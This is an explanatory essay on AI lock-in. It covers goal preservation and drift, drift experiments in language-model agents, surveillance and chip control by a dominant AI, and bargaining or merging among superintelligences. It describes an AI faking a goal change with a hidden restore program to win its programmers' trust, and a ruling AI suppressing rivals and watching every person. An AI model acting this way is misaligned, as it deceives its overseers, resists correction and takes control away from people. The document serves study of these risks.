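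A series of changes can also reverse an AI's original goal, even if each change makes sense under the goal it holds at the time. In another example from Miller and colleagues, an AI that values paperclips allies with one that values thumbtacks, and both adopt a goal that gives half its weight to each. A stronger AI then threatens war unless they adopt its goal, which values thumbtacks and treats paperclips as bad. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks can outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the original paperclip maximiser now works to eliminate paperclips. It could have prevented this by including in its first change a ban on any later change that its original utility function would count as a loss.

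An AI would usually do even better by pretending to change its goal. It might plant a hidden program that restores the old goal once the danger has passed. Other agents would look for hard-to-fake evidence that the change was real. After the change, the AI would also search for the hidden program, because it would no longer want its old goal back.

Miller and colleagues argue that an AI may have an incentive to change its utility function, but they exempt an AI that is by far the most powerful agent, because it need not worry about how others treat it. A single ruler would therefore lose most of this incentive once it was secure. But it may already have changed its goal while gaining power, to win its programmers' trust, and the compromise would then be the goal that lasts. In a closed set of rulers, the incentive may never disappear, because each member still has to deal with the others.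 The assumption of a fixed goal is therefore easier to defend for a single ruler than for several.

### Storing the goal without errors

Once an AI has settled on a goal, it has to store it. Storage is the best understood part of the problem, because digital data can be copied exactly. Suppose an AI keeps ten copies of its goal at separate sites. Each copy has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the AI replaces any failed copy at the end of the year. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. Over a billion years, the chance of losing all ten in any one year is about one in 100 billion.

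Without repairs, the copies would not last nearly as long. After a century, each would have a 63% chance of having failed, and the chance that all ten had failed would be about 1%. After 500 years, the chance that all ten had failed would be 94%.

The result also depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose an event that ruins all ten copies at once, such as a faulty update sent to every site, has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. The yearly risk of total loss is then about 100 trillion times higher than before, and the chance of loss over a million years is 63%. Adding another ten copies would reduce the independent part of the yearly risk to 10^-40 but leave the total at about one in a million. Repairs can also create a shared risk. If every site restores its copy from a single master file, an error in that file can overwrite nine good copies.

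*AGI and Lock-in* argues that it is reasonable to assume small hardware faults occur independently, but not to assume the same of damage from larger accidents, since a meteor that hits a computer damages all its data at once. Storing copies around the world protects against local accidents, but an AI would have to prevent or survive global catastrophes and deliberate attacks by other means.

Small faults can also alter a copy without destroying it. Suppose each stored bit has a 10^-11 chance of flipping each day, and the AI keeps five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value once a day. An error then becomes permanent only if at least three of the five copies flip on the same day, which has a chance of about 10^-32 per bit per day. For a petabyte of data (8 × 10^15 bits) kept for a billion years, the chance of at least one permanent error is about 0.003%. With three copies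 of each bit, the same data would pick up nearly 900,000 permanent errors.

More efficient codes can protect against errors equally well with less extra storage. Under standard assumptions, lengthening a sufficiently long message by a constant factor can make its chance of error as small as one likes.

An AI also has to compute without errors, since a mistake in one step can spoil every later one. The simplest protection is to run each step several times on different hardware and use the most common answer. If every extra run cuts the chance of an uncorrected error tenfold, a calculation with 10^18 steps needs 20 runs of each step to keep the total risk at about 1%, and a calculation a thousand times longer needs 23.

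The number of runs per step therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even an enormously longer calculation needs few extra runs per step. A calculation that takes w operations without protection takes a number proportional to w log w with it. Random hardware errors are therefore a poor reason to expect an AI's goal to decay.

### How learning could change a goal

Error correction keeps data intact and makes programs run as written, but a program that runs exactly as written can still end up with different values. An AI that acts in the world has to learn new facts and improve its rules of thumb. If its values are mixed in with those rules, some of what it learns may change its values.

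Human values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that these shifts probably exist because they were useful to our ancestors. Humans follow rules of thumb that once tended to produce many descendants, rather than aiming directly at having as many as possible, and the best rule depends on a person's circumstances. There would be less reason for an AI to develop changeable goals if it aimed directly at almost exactly what its training rewarded.

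Omohundro expects self-improving AIs to move towards explicit utility functions because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in a circle. An AI that noticed such a loop in its own preferences would have a reason to remove it. But it could do so in several ways, and the original preferences do not determine which city should rank first. An AI that starts with inconsistent preferences may therefore have to change them before it has a utility function it can keep fixed.

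Even a cleanly separated utility function can fail if it refers to things that the AI later stops believing in. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis (an ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains). His example is an AI that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The AI then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. Its stored goal is unchanged, but the AI can no longer use it to determine which states of the world are better.

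De Blanc proposes translating each state in the new model into states of the old one, then applying the old utility function. His method searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

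A computer search for the best translation, run ten times from random starting points, matched the right-hand end of the new corridor to the right-hand end of the old one, so the agent's goal survived. The new middle position corresponded about half to the old second position and half to the old third. If the goal had been to stand in the second position, the translated function would have given about half the full utility for standing in the middle, which was not part of the original goal.

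De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also searches for matching structure, so it offers little help when what the AI values turns out not to exist. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants to maximise the number of souls in heaven and then concludes that there is no heaven.

An AI's motive to preserve its goal does not tell it how to translate that goal into a new model of the world. It can reject a new goal by comparing its results with those of the old one, but it cannot compare two translations of the old goal without already knowing how that goal applies to the new model. Defining the goal entirely in terms of the AI's own inputs would avoid the problem, since the inputs keep the same form when the model changes, but the AI might then manipulate its inputs and ignore the outside world. An AI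 that had a nearly correct model of physics when it fixed its goal would face this problem less often, although it could not be sure that the problem would never recur.

### Trusting a more capable successor

An AI that builds a better successor cannot check in advance every decision the successor will make. If it could, it would hardly need the successor. *Vingean reflection* means trusting a future agent to use its intelligence for one's own goals without predicting exactly what it will do.

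An AI might try to preserve its goal by building a successor that acts only after proving that an action serves that goal. To approve the design, the AI would need to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, Löb's theorem is an obstacle. According to the theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods.

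The AI can prove that a weaker system is reliable, but each generation would then have to reason with a weaker system than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 in their work on tiling agents, which approve successors built on the same pattern as themselves. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. It also proposes letting the successor think but not act, which in a self-modifying AI could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

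An AI can also trust its future selves too easily. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes agents that do this without a reason and put off a task forever because they always expect to do it later. The positive results at that time covered only limited kinds of decision-making, such as looking for an option above some acceptable threshold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offered two logics that avoid this. The obstacle therefore affects only some ways of reasoning, but no one has used the alternatives to prove that a real AI's successor is safe.

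Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test can always finish and correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is an improvement. Their proof uses a candidate program that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the test or hiding its code still does not guarantee correct answers.

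An AI that mainly wants to keep its goal can do so without a perfect check, by accepting only the successors it can prove to be better. It will miss infinitely many real improvements this way, which might matter a great deal if it is competing with rivals but much less if it is in control and has none.

The theorem also does not apply if the AI sets limits in advance on how many candidates it tests and for how long. But those limits allow another kind of failure. For example, suppose a test has 100 tasks and a time limit. The first AI can solve all 100 tasks but takes too long on every one, so it scores 0. Each new version passes the test because it learns to solve one task quickly, even though it loses the ability to solve another. After 50 updates, the score has risen to 50, while the number of tasks the AI can solve given enough time has fallen from 100 to 50. Moser and colleagues suggest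 repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

If each redesign had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a lasting change in the AI's goal, a million redesigns would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. The AI could reduce this risk by redesigning itself less often. Once it has made all the major technological discoveries, it may need few new designs, and storing exact copies of itself is much easier than redesigning itself safely.

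### Protecting a goal from drift

Finnveden and colleagues ask how an institution made up of AIs could keep the same goals even if the goals of some of those AIs drift.

The main proposed remedy for goal drift is to store an AI, or a digital copy of a human mind, that understands the original goal in detail, and to consult it on difficult cases. Each time, the institution starts a fresh copy, explains the situation and asks for a judgement. The fresh copy has had little chance to drift because it has not spent centuries at work. Working AIs can also return regularly to an earlier, well-tested state. Those that need long experience to do their jobs can work under supervisors who have had less exposure to influences that might change their goals.

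But a fresh copy still has to learn about a world that may have changed a lot. Whoever briefs it can influence its answer by choosing what to tell it and in what order. The institution could therefore start several copies, give each a different summary, let them discuss how to brief the others, and take a majority vote.

Voting works well against random drift. If each of nine copies has an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly, the chance that most of them do is about 0.09%. But voting, like keeping extra copies of stored data, doesn't protect against something that affects every copy. If an argument has a 10% chance of misleading all nine at once, the risk of a wrong decision is still 10%.

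Suppose an institution aims to maximize happiness, and one of its AIs finds an argument for a design that seems to produce happiness twice as efficiently. The argument is wrong, but the AIs are all copies with the same flaw in their reasoning, so they all accept it and approve the design, and happiness falls. The institution could have made one particular design its goal from the start, but any mistake in that design would then have been permanent.

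The institution could also check for drift by testing its AIs in simulations and examining their internal workings. Simulations can't cover every input, because some are hard for testers to produce but easy for an AI to recognise. For example, multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible. An AI could behave well until someone showed it the two prime factors of a well-known number, and testers who couldn't find those factors couldn't include them in a simulation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising AIs whenever such an input appears, and using tools that reveal their reasoning.

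These tools might not be available for a superintelligence, because in most of the tests that Finnveden and colleagues propose, the testers are at least as capable as the AI they test. An institution would have to either rely on many weaker testers to check each slightly stronger AI or stop improving its AIs.

If an argument regularly made AIs disagree with their earlier selves, a cautious institution could stop considering it. It could also ban all inquiry that might change its values, including most philosophy, and, as a last resort, halt technological progress. With nothing new to learn, its AIs would have little reason to change their values.

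These measures could have very serious drawbacks. An institution that stopped doing philosophy would keep any mistakes in its original values, and one that stopped developing technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. It might also be hard to stop one without the other, because new technology often raises questions about how to use it safely. Resetting and testing AIs could do serious harm if they have experiences that matter morally. But institutions that continued doing philosophy might all arrive at similar values, in which case only those that refused to do it could preserve very different ones.

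Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They are less certain about this than about storing information or preventing outside disruption. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop changing altogether. A superintelligence that kept learning and rebuilding itself would have a weaker guarantee.

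### Goal drift in today's language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure goal drift in agents built from language models, which take a goal from written instructions and have no explicit utility function. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates several such agents and defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to depart from its instructed goal over time. The experiments compared an agent's behaviour with a neutral baseline, either when its surroundings offered competing goals or after it had pursued another goal as a means to its main one. They followed agents through more than 100,000 tokens of text, or roughly 75,000 words.

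All the agents tended to drift more when a task required them to adapt over a long period and when the experimenters pressured them to change course. Further tests suggested that pattern-matching was part of the cause. As the record of their past actions grew longer, the agents became more likely to continue the patterns in it.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent agents in a simulation of stock trading, with the goal of maximising profits for a fictional hedge fund. These agents kept to the goal well, even under pressure. But when the experimenters gave them records in which weaker agents had already drifted from the goal, the stronger agents often adopted the drift instead of correcting it.

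Both experiments support the concern that goals can shift through ordinary processing when they are not separate from the rest of an agent's thinking. No hardware failed, and the original instruction did not change. The results are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence with an explicit utility function. The experiments also do not test Omohundro's prediction, because they measured whether the agents followed an instruction, not whether they would refuse an offer to replace it.

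The newer experiment is more informative about the remedy of consulting restored originals. This kind of drift comes from text an agent has read, so a fresh copy that has not read that text starts without the drift. But the agents that inherited drift had also started fresh, and picked it up from another agent's record. An institution could therefore pass drift on to a restored original by briefing it with a drifted AI's files.

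## How a dominant AI could stop new competitors from appearing

An AI that has taken control and can keep its goal must still prevent anyone else from growing strong enough to challenge it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues in detail that it could. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that a dominant institution already has uncontested power and can make any number of reliably loyal AIs. They conclude that nobody from the same civilisation could overthrow it.

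The argument depends heavily on these assumptions. It is about whether a ruler that already has every advantage could still lose them, so it does not cover an institution with a near-equal rival or one whose AIs are only mostly loyal.

### Ruling without outside help

Governments fall to their own people when soldiers, police or officials change sides, or when rebels defeat forces that stay loyal. If loyal AIs hold all the important posts, none of them will change sides, so rebels would have to defeat the institution's forces. Finnveden and colleagues consider a rebel victory implausible when the difference in power is large enough.

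A general strike can bring down a government that needs miners, lorry drivers and power-station staff. The institution doesn't need them, because its AIs are at least as good as humans at every job and can supply its energy and materials as well as command its army. To hurt it, outsiders have to do something actively harmful rather than just refuse to cooperate, and the institution can watch for that.

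In principle, a dominant AI could remove the danger of new competitors by replacing the whole population with loyal AIs. Finnveden and colleagues think this is far more than stability requires. They expect that a less extreme option, assigning one loyal AI to watch each person at all times, would also be more than enough.

Watchers would make mistakes, but the institution keeps copies of everything important around the world, so a serious plot would need many steps. If each step had a 10% chance of exposing the plot, a 50-step plot would have about a 0.5% chance of staying secret. The institution could also learn from each near miss. This argument is weakest for attacks that need very few visible steps.

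### Weapons, rival institutions and departures

The institution might not have to watch everything. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it mainly needs to control military capabilities and travel beyond its reach.

A challenger could try to build up forces until the institution was no longer dominant. This would require factories, energy and recruits on a scale that is hard to hide, so even light surveillance might reveal it. A challenger could also try to destroy the institution, but its copies are spread across the Earth, so this would take weapons that cause worldwide destruction. Preventing their use might require intensive surveillance. Any civilisation that wanted to survive such weapons would also have to prevent their use, so it might need the same surveillance even if it were not trying to rule forever.

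The institution would also have to stop unauthorised departures into space, at least until it controlled the places settlers could reach, because a colony outside its control could grow into a rival.

Human dictatorships usually censor ideas as well. An institution run by loyal AIs would have less reason to, since a hostile public could not remove it. Finnveden and colleagues mention two possible exceptions. If some arguments could change the AIs' own goals, the institution would want to keep those arguments from spreading. It might also have to suppress research into more capable AI if it depended on a less capable kind for its more stable goals.

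### A constitution enforced by AI

William MacAskill describes one such regime in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant country, company or world government writes a constitution, which can be very complex, and trains an AI that understands it and has the goal of enforcing it. The AI might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police robot might obey the constitution, prevent anyone from building robots that don't, and consult the AI when the rules are unclear.

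The regime guards against drift by storing copies of this AI and reloading the original from time to time to check the working AIs. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about the American constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court's interpretation.

A regime could also reduce its need for surveillance by designing loyal subjects. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks a dictator after the arrival of advanced AI would probably have the population's sincere support. A ruler who was certain that nobody would rebel would not need to watch anyone. But the ruler would need some basis for that certainty, and testing the subjects' loyalty is itself a kind of surveillance.

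None of this has to work perfectly from the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that can secure its power for only 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on, doubling each time. After ten such periods, it would have ruled for 10,230 years.

Even with longer periods of rule, the government would almost certainly lose power eventually if the risk in each period stayed the same. At 5% per period, it would have a 60% chance of surviving ten periods, and that chance would keep falling towards zero. If the risk started at 5% and halved each period, the government would have about a 90% chance of never losing power. It therefore has to reduce the risk quickly enough to limit the total across all periods, while it is still learning how to do so.

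### The cost of one watcher per person

Finnveden and colleagues argue that even constant, human-level surveillance would eventually be affordable. In 2022, renting eight A100 chips, which were commonly used for AI at the time, cost about $10 an hour. Together they could perform 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second, probably at least as many as a human brain.

Watching one person around the clock on this hardware would cost $10 × 8,760 hours, or about $88,000 a year. Watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times world output. To bring the total down to 1% of world output, the price would have to fall about 600-fold, to around $146 per person a year. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) similarly estimates that universal monitoring would cost less than 1% of world output at about $140 per person.

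How soon the price could fall that far depends on how fast computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Finnveden and colleagues cite historical falls in the price of computation of 6- to 300-fold per decade. Epoch AI found that the performance of AI chips per dollar of purchase price grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, a rate that would compound to 54-fold over a decade. Better algorithms also let AIs do the same work with less computation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year.

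| Trend | Fall in price | Time for a 600-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, slow end of the historical range | 6-fold per decade | 36 years |
| AI chips, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 54-fold per decade | 16 years |
| Computation, fast end of the historical range | 300-fold per decade | 11 years |
| A given test score (*The Price of Progress*) | 5- to 10-fold per year | 3 to 4 years |

The last row is the least certain because it covers only a few years and competition between sellers caused part of the fall. Solving a test problem is also very different from watching a person for a year.

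Rental prices have fallen much more slowly. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals put the H100, the A100's successor, at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. An H100 does roughly three times the work of an A100, so computing power that cost $10 an hour in 2022 now costs about $7 to $9. Even the slowest trend in the table would have cut that to about $5.

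Chip rents have risen mainly because demand has outrun supply. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents rose 35% during 2026, and that even six-year-old A100s cost more than in January. A dominant institution could own the chip factories and avoid paying market rents, but it would still need enough chips.

Giving every living person their own brain-scale AI watcher would take about 21 billion H100s. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 had the combined performance of about 5 million H100s. At that rate, making enough chips would take about a thousand years, and making them within a decade would require a hundred times the output. Universal surveillance would therefore require a great expansion of industry, better chips, or AIs that can do the job with less computation.

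The institution could also use full-scale watchers sparingly. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while simple software flags suspicious behaviour and sends only the flagged recordings to a human officer. At the 2022 price, 1% of world output would pay for a brain-scale AI to watch each person for about 15 hours a year, or 2.4 minutes a day. That might be enough if the software chose the right recordings. A careful plotter would try to avoid being flagged, so the institution would also have to check some recordings at random.

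Economic growth would help too. If AI made the world ten times richer, the price would need to fall only 60-fold instead of 600-fold, which would take about 10 years at Epoch AI's rate. The cost is therefore a serious obstacle for a ruling AI that takes over tomorrow, but probably a temporary one. It may matter most in the early years, when the ruling AI is also least experienced.

### Why AIs are harder to watch than humans

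A loyal AI is at least as capable as a human it watches, but it may be less capable than another AI it watches. Finnveden and colleagues note that a loyal AI might see everything a more capable AI does and still fail to understand the purpose or consequences of those actions.

For example, an outside AI might design a new industrial enzyme. The watcher can read the design and confirm that the enzyme works as described, but it may not recognize that two other products, designed elsewhere, would turn the enzyme into a weapon. More recordings would not help, because the watcher already has all the relevant information but cannot interpret it.

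The institution therefore has to stay at the technical frontier or ban any AI better than its own. Staying at the frontier means repeatedly redesigning its AIs, and each redesign could change their goals. Banning better AIs lets the institution keep well-tested designs, but it then has to find every secret research project, including those that need only a few people.

The number of outside AIs is less of a problem than their ability. They could multiply much faster than humans, but each needs hardware. If a watcher needs about as much computing power as the AI it watches, and outside AIs use 10% of the world's computing power, watching them all takes about another 10%. The institution could reduce the computing power needed for watching by limiting how much outsiders have.

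### Controlling the hardware

An AI cannot run without chips, so a dominant AI that controlled the chip supply could prevent a rival AI from growing without monitoring every person. This would be easier than watching everyone, because it would have to inspect factories and data centres, which are far fewer in number than the world's 8 billion people.

The market for AI chips is already concentrated. According to Epoch AI, about 80% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 went to three families of Nvidia chips. A dominant AI could take control of the few companies that design and make the most advanced chips, then decide who receives them and what they may run.

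An AI that controls the hardware could also monitor potential rivals much more easily if they are digital. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, points out that whoever controls the server running a virtual environment could monitor and control everything about the digital people inside it. Those people could leave only by reaching another computer.

The ruler would have to collect or monitor the chips people already own as well as control new production, because the rise in A100 rental prices shows that old chips can stay useful for years. A dangerous AI may also come to need less hardware. If chips became 1.5 times cheaper each year, that would explain only part of a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in the price of achieving a given test score. Better algorithms and competition between sellers would account for the remaining factor of about 3 to 7.

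If a rival AI needed 100,000 chips today and better algorithms cut that number to a third each year, it would need about 400 chips after five years and fewer than two after ten. A limit on chips that was generous at first would have to tighten until it covered ordinary offices and homes. Controlling hardware would therefore delay rivals, but in the long run the dominant AI would also have to stop outsiders from improving algorithms, or stay so far ahead that a small rival posed no threat.

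Hardware controls would cover the most capable potential rivals, but they would not stop humans with biological weapons, so the institution would have to monitor laboratories separately.

### Cyberattacks on a centralised ruler

Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could be overthrown. A hack might do much more damage in a world that relied on one institution than in a world with many independent powers.

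An institution whose soldiers, inspectors and engineers are all copies of one AI is loyal because they are identical, but this also means that a single flaw may let an attacker take over all of them. The attacker could do most of the preparation on one computer, without the long series of visible steps that would give away an ordinary plot.

The institution could use several different designs and keep some copies disconnected. Extra designs help only if they are unlikely to fail together, as with spare copies of a stored goal.

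This solution creates another problem, because the institution would have to make sure that several different kinds of mind all had the same goal. Adding more kinds would protect it better from hackers but also create more ways for the minds to disagree. Finnveden and colleagues also expect that an institution could stop people from building computer viruses, but that relies on the surveillance already working.

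### Rivals from within

The ruler's own AIs are best placed to challenge it, because they already have its weapons and know its procedures. Some of them might change their goals as they work in different places and learn different things. Regular resets and majority votes could control many of these changes, but the ruler also has to consider whether the changed AIs could work together.

Suppose that one copy in a thousand has turned against the ruler, each for its own reasons. A rebel that approached another copy at random would have a 99.9% chance of finding a loyal one, which would report it. Its chance of recruiting two allies this way would be one in a million. Rebels could do better if they recognised one another through their work, but they might still want quite different things.

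If a persuasive argument turns half of the copies toward the same new goal at once, each changed copy that approaches another has an even chance of finding an ally that shares its goal. A shared change is therefore far more dangerous than a much larger number of separate ones, and AIs built as copies are unusually likely to change together.

A fault could also spread without persuading anyone. Diseases evolve because organisms occasionally make errors when copying their genes. Finnveden and colleagues argue that digital error correction would almost eliminate these errors. The AIs would still differ in what they had learned, but supervisors could reset them often and look for any bug that seemed to be copying itself.

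For example, suppose some AIs pick up a habit of recommending themselves for new jobs, and in each round of copying the institution makes 1% more copies of them than of the others. If one AI in a million starts with the habit, it would take nearly 1,400 rounds for half of them to have it. Resetting every AI to the original every 100 rounds would remove the habit while fewer than three in a million had it. But fresh copies would pick it up again if an AI had written it into the manuals they all read, much as the stock-trading agents picked up drift from other agents' records.

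Parts of the institution might also compete for resources. If two divisions both want to maximise forest on an island, each should give up land that the other can use better, though they could disagree about which can use it better. If the institution rewarded each division for its own trees, they would have a reason to fight over land, even if that left the island with less forest.

Copies of one person would have reasons to compete with each other from the beginning. Finnveden and colleagues note that human goals refer partly to oneself, so the copies could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. MacAskill imagines a regime with a copy of Stalin in every seat of the Politburo and every post in the army and police, and thinks it could last indefinitely if no outsiders interfered. But a Stalin who wanted to rule would face thousands of others who each wanted the same job. A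 goal that refers to the state of the world, such as the amount of forest, is much safer to copy.

Even with such a goal, separate divisions might gradually interpret it differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having a central authority interpret the goal while the other AIs try to do what it wants. This gives everyone the same answer in unclear cases, but an error by the central authority, or an attack on it, affects them all. The institution could have several interpreters settle their disagreements before announcing a decision.

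### Whether a ruler without rivals would decay

MacAskill expects a world government to last longer because it has no competitors to force it to change. Robin Hanson suggests in *Will World Government Rot?* that the lack of competitors might instead cause it to decay. He argues that some systems, such as industries with many firms, keep renewing themselves, while others gradually become rigid and die, as a world government might.

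The closest comparison he draws to an AI is with large software systems. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, they tie together parts that used to be separate, so every later change takes more work. Tidying up the structure helps only for a time, and someone almost always ends up discarding the program and writing a new one. Laws grow more complicated in much the same way, although reformers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law.

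Hanson also cites evidence that older firms grow more slowly, that industries dominated by very few firms innovate much less, and that empires consistently rise and fall. He later added *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Scheffer and colleagues, as evidence that ancient states decayed with time.

This evidence supports stagnation more than collapse. Hanson himself notes that a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age. A firm that grows slowly may lose its customers to a younger one, programmers discard old software because they can write a replacement, and many empires had neighbours ready to take their land. A ruler with no rivals can grow slowly for a long time without losing anything. To lose control, it would have to become too incompetent to stop a rival from starting.

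A dominant AI whose capability declined steadily would eventually lose even a large lead over outsiders. If it began 1,000 times as capable as any outsider and lost 1% of its capability each year while outsiders stayed the same, they would catch up in about 690 years. To stay in control for millions of years, it would have to stop or reverse the decline.

A dominant AI would have tools for stopping new competitors that no empire had. It could restore an early version of itself, from before complications built up, and ask that version to inspect the current system. It could also set up teams of copies to design competing replacements for each part of its administration, test them in simulations, and adopt the best. The AI would shut down failed designs, much as failed firms close in a market, but it would keep control throughout.

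A restored copy of the original AI is probably better at detecting changed goals than lost competence. It can tell whether the current system still has its original goals. But it knows nothing about machines and procedures developed later, so it may be unable to run them or to judge whether a simpler arrangement would work. Replacing the whole system with the original would remove the complications, but also everything the AI had learned since.

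Internal tests have a different weakness, because the ruler chooses what they measure. If it scored its security divisions by how many plots they uncovered, for example, a division could score well by finding harmless plots while missing a dangerous one. Every competing design would face the same flawed test. An outside rival would expose the flaw by exploiting it, but the ruler wants to prevent that. It could pay teams to make real attacks on the system, which would make the test more realistic but also train potential rebels.

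A commenter on Hanson's post argues that centralised systems last only when their parts can succeed or fail independently, so that a failure in one part does not bring down the rest. This independence would reduce decay but give the parts more opportunity to become rivals, and the ruler could lose control of them. Controlling the parts tightly would reduce that risk, but the ruler could then become rigid.

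In the later *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considers a world government run by futarchy, his proposal that people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. He had expected world governments of the existing kinds to be too incompetent to last long. But he now worries that a futarchy with the goal of preserving itself and pleasing its residents might be quite effective at preventing rivals, even as its civilisation slowly shrank towards extinction.

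This narrows the objection considerably, since a superintelligence should be able to govern at least as competently as a betting market. It also separates two kinds of decay, because a ruler might stay good at suppressing rivals while everything else it governs gets worse. It would then face no outside threat and, depending on its goal, might have no reason to improve.

Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change that new technology is least likely to remove. He thinks it could disappear if one power gained a large enough lead, but says he is far from confident in this reasoning. Hanson leaves open why some systems renew themselves and others rot, and whether keeping a government simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot. There is no direct historical test, because the firms, programs and empires in his evidence all had outsiders who could replace them,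 and none could bring back its founders to inspect what it had become.

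## How several superintelligences could combine or share control

A superintelligence may never be able to rule alone if rivals arrive within a few weeks of it. If several superintelligences with different fixed goals hold power, they will stop competing only when they agree on who gets what, and the agreement has to last for as long as any of them could break it.

The superintelligences could reach such an agreement by merging or by dividing control. In a merger, they replace themselves with one agent that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. This leaves no separate party to break the deal, but each of them has to trust the new agent with everything it owns. In a lasting division, each keeps its own goal and controls its own share of the resources. This requires less trust at the start, but several armed agents remain, and each must keep preferring peace to war.

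### Why war leaves room for a deal

Even the winner of a war loses something, so both sides would do better to agree on the result they expect without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever fail to do this. He compares them to two people who can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives both of them more than $30 is better for both than a fight.

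Suppose two superintelligences, A and B, are considering war. A would win with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy 20% of all resources. A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the present total from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A prefers peace if its share is above 0.48, and B prefers peace if A's share is below 0.68. Fearon calls the space between these limits the bargaining range. In his notation it runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is A's chance of winning and the two c terms are the costs of war to each side (here 0.12 and 0.08).

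A and B would disagree about which deal in this range to choose. One standard answer is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over war. If A's share is x, the product is (x − 0.48)(0.68 − x), which is largest at x = 0.58. Each side gets what it could expect from war plus half of the 20% that war would have destroyed. A's share is slightly below its 60% chance of winning because, as the likelier winner, it expects to lose more from the destruction.

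The range of acceptable deals shrinks as war becomes less destructive. If A and B could fight almost entirely by hacking, and the war destroyed only 2% of resources, A's share would have to fall between 0.588 and 0.608. A small misjudgement by either side could then make a deal impossible.

### Merging into one agent

In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares AIs to companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade must keep bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but must then get managers and staff to serve the merged company's interests instead of their own.

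Two AIs might avoid both kinds of cost by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and property to it. They would need to check the new AI only while building it, which Dai expects to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

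The weighted average comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates it for an agent that acts on behalf of several parties. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. If the parties share the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. A Pareto-optimal merger of superintelligences that share the same beliefs should therefore maximise such a sum.

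A merged AI need not divide resources in proportion to the weights it gives each goal. Suppose A and B merge with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each one's utility equals the fraction of a single resource that goes to its goal. If A's goal gets x and B's gets the rest, the merged AI's utility is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), or 0.4 + 0.2x. This is largest when x is 1, so the merged AI spends everything on A's goal. B's utility is then 0, which is less than its 0.32 from war.

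The result is very different if each side's utility is the logarithm of its fraction of the resource, so that every doubling adds the same utility. The sum is then 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.6, so the merged AI splits the resource 60 to 40.

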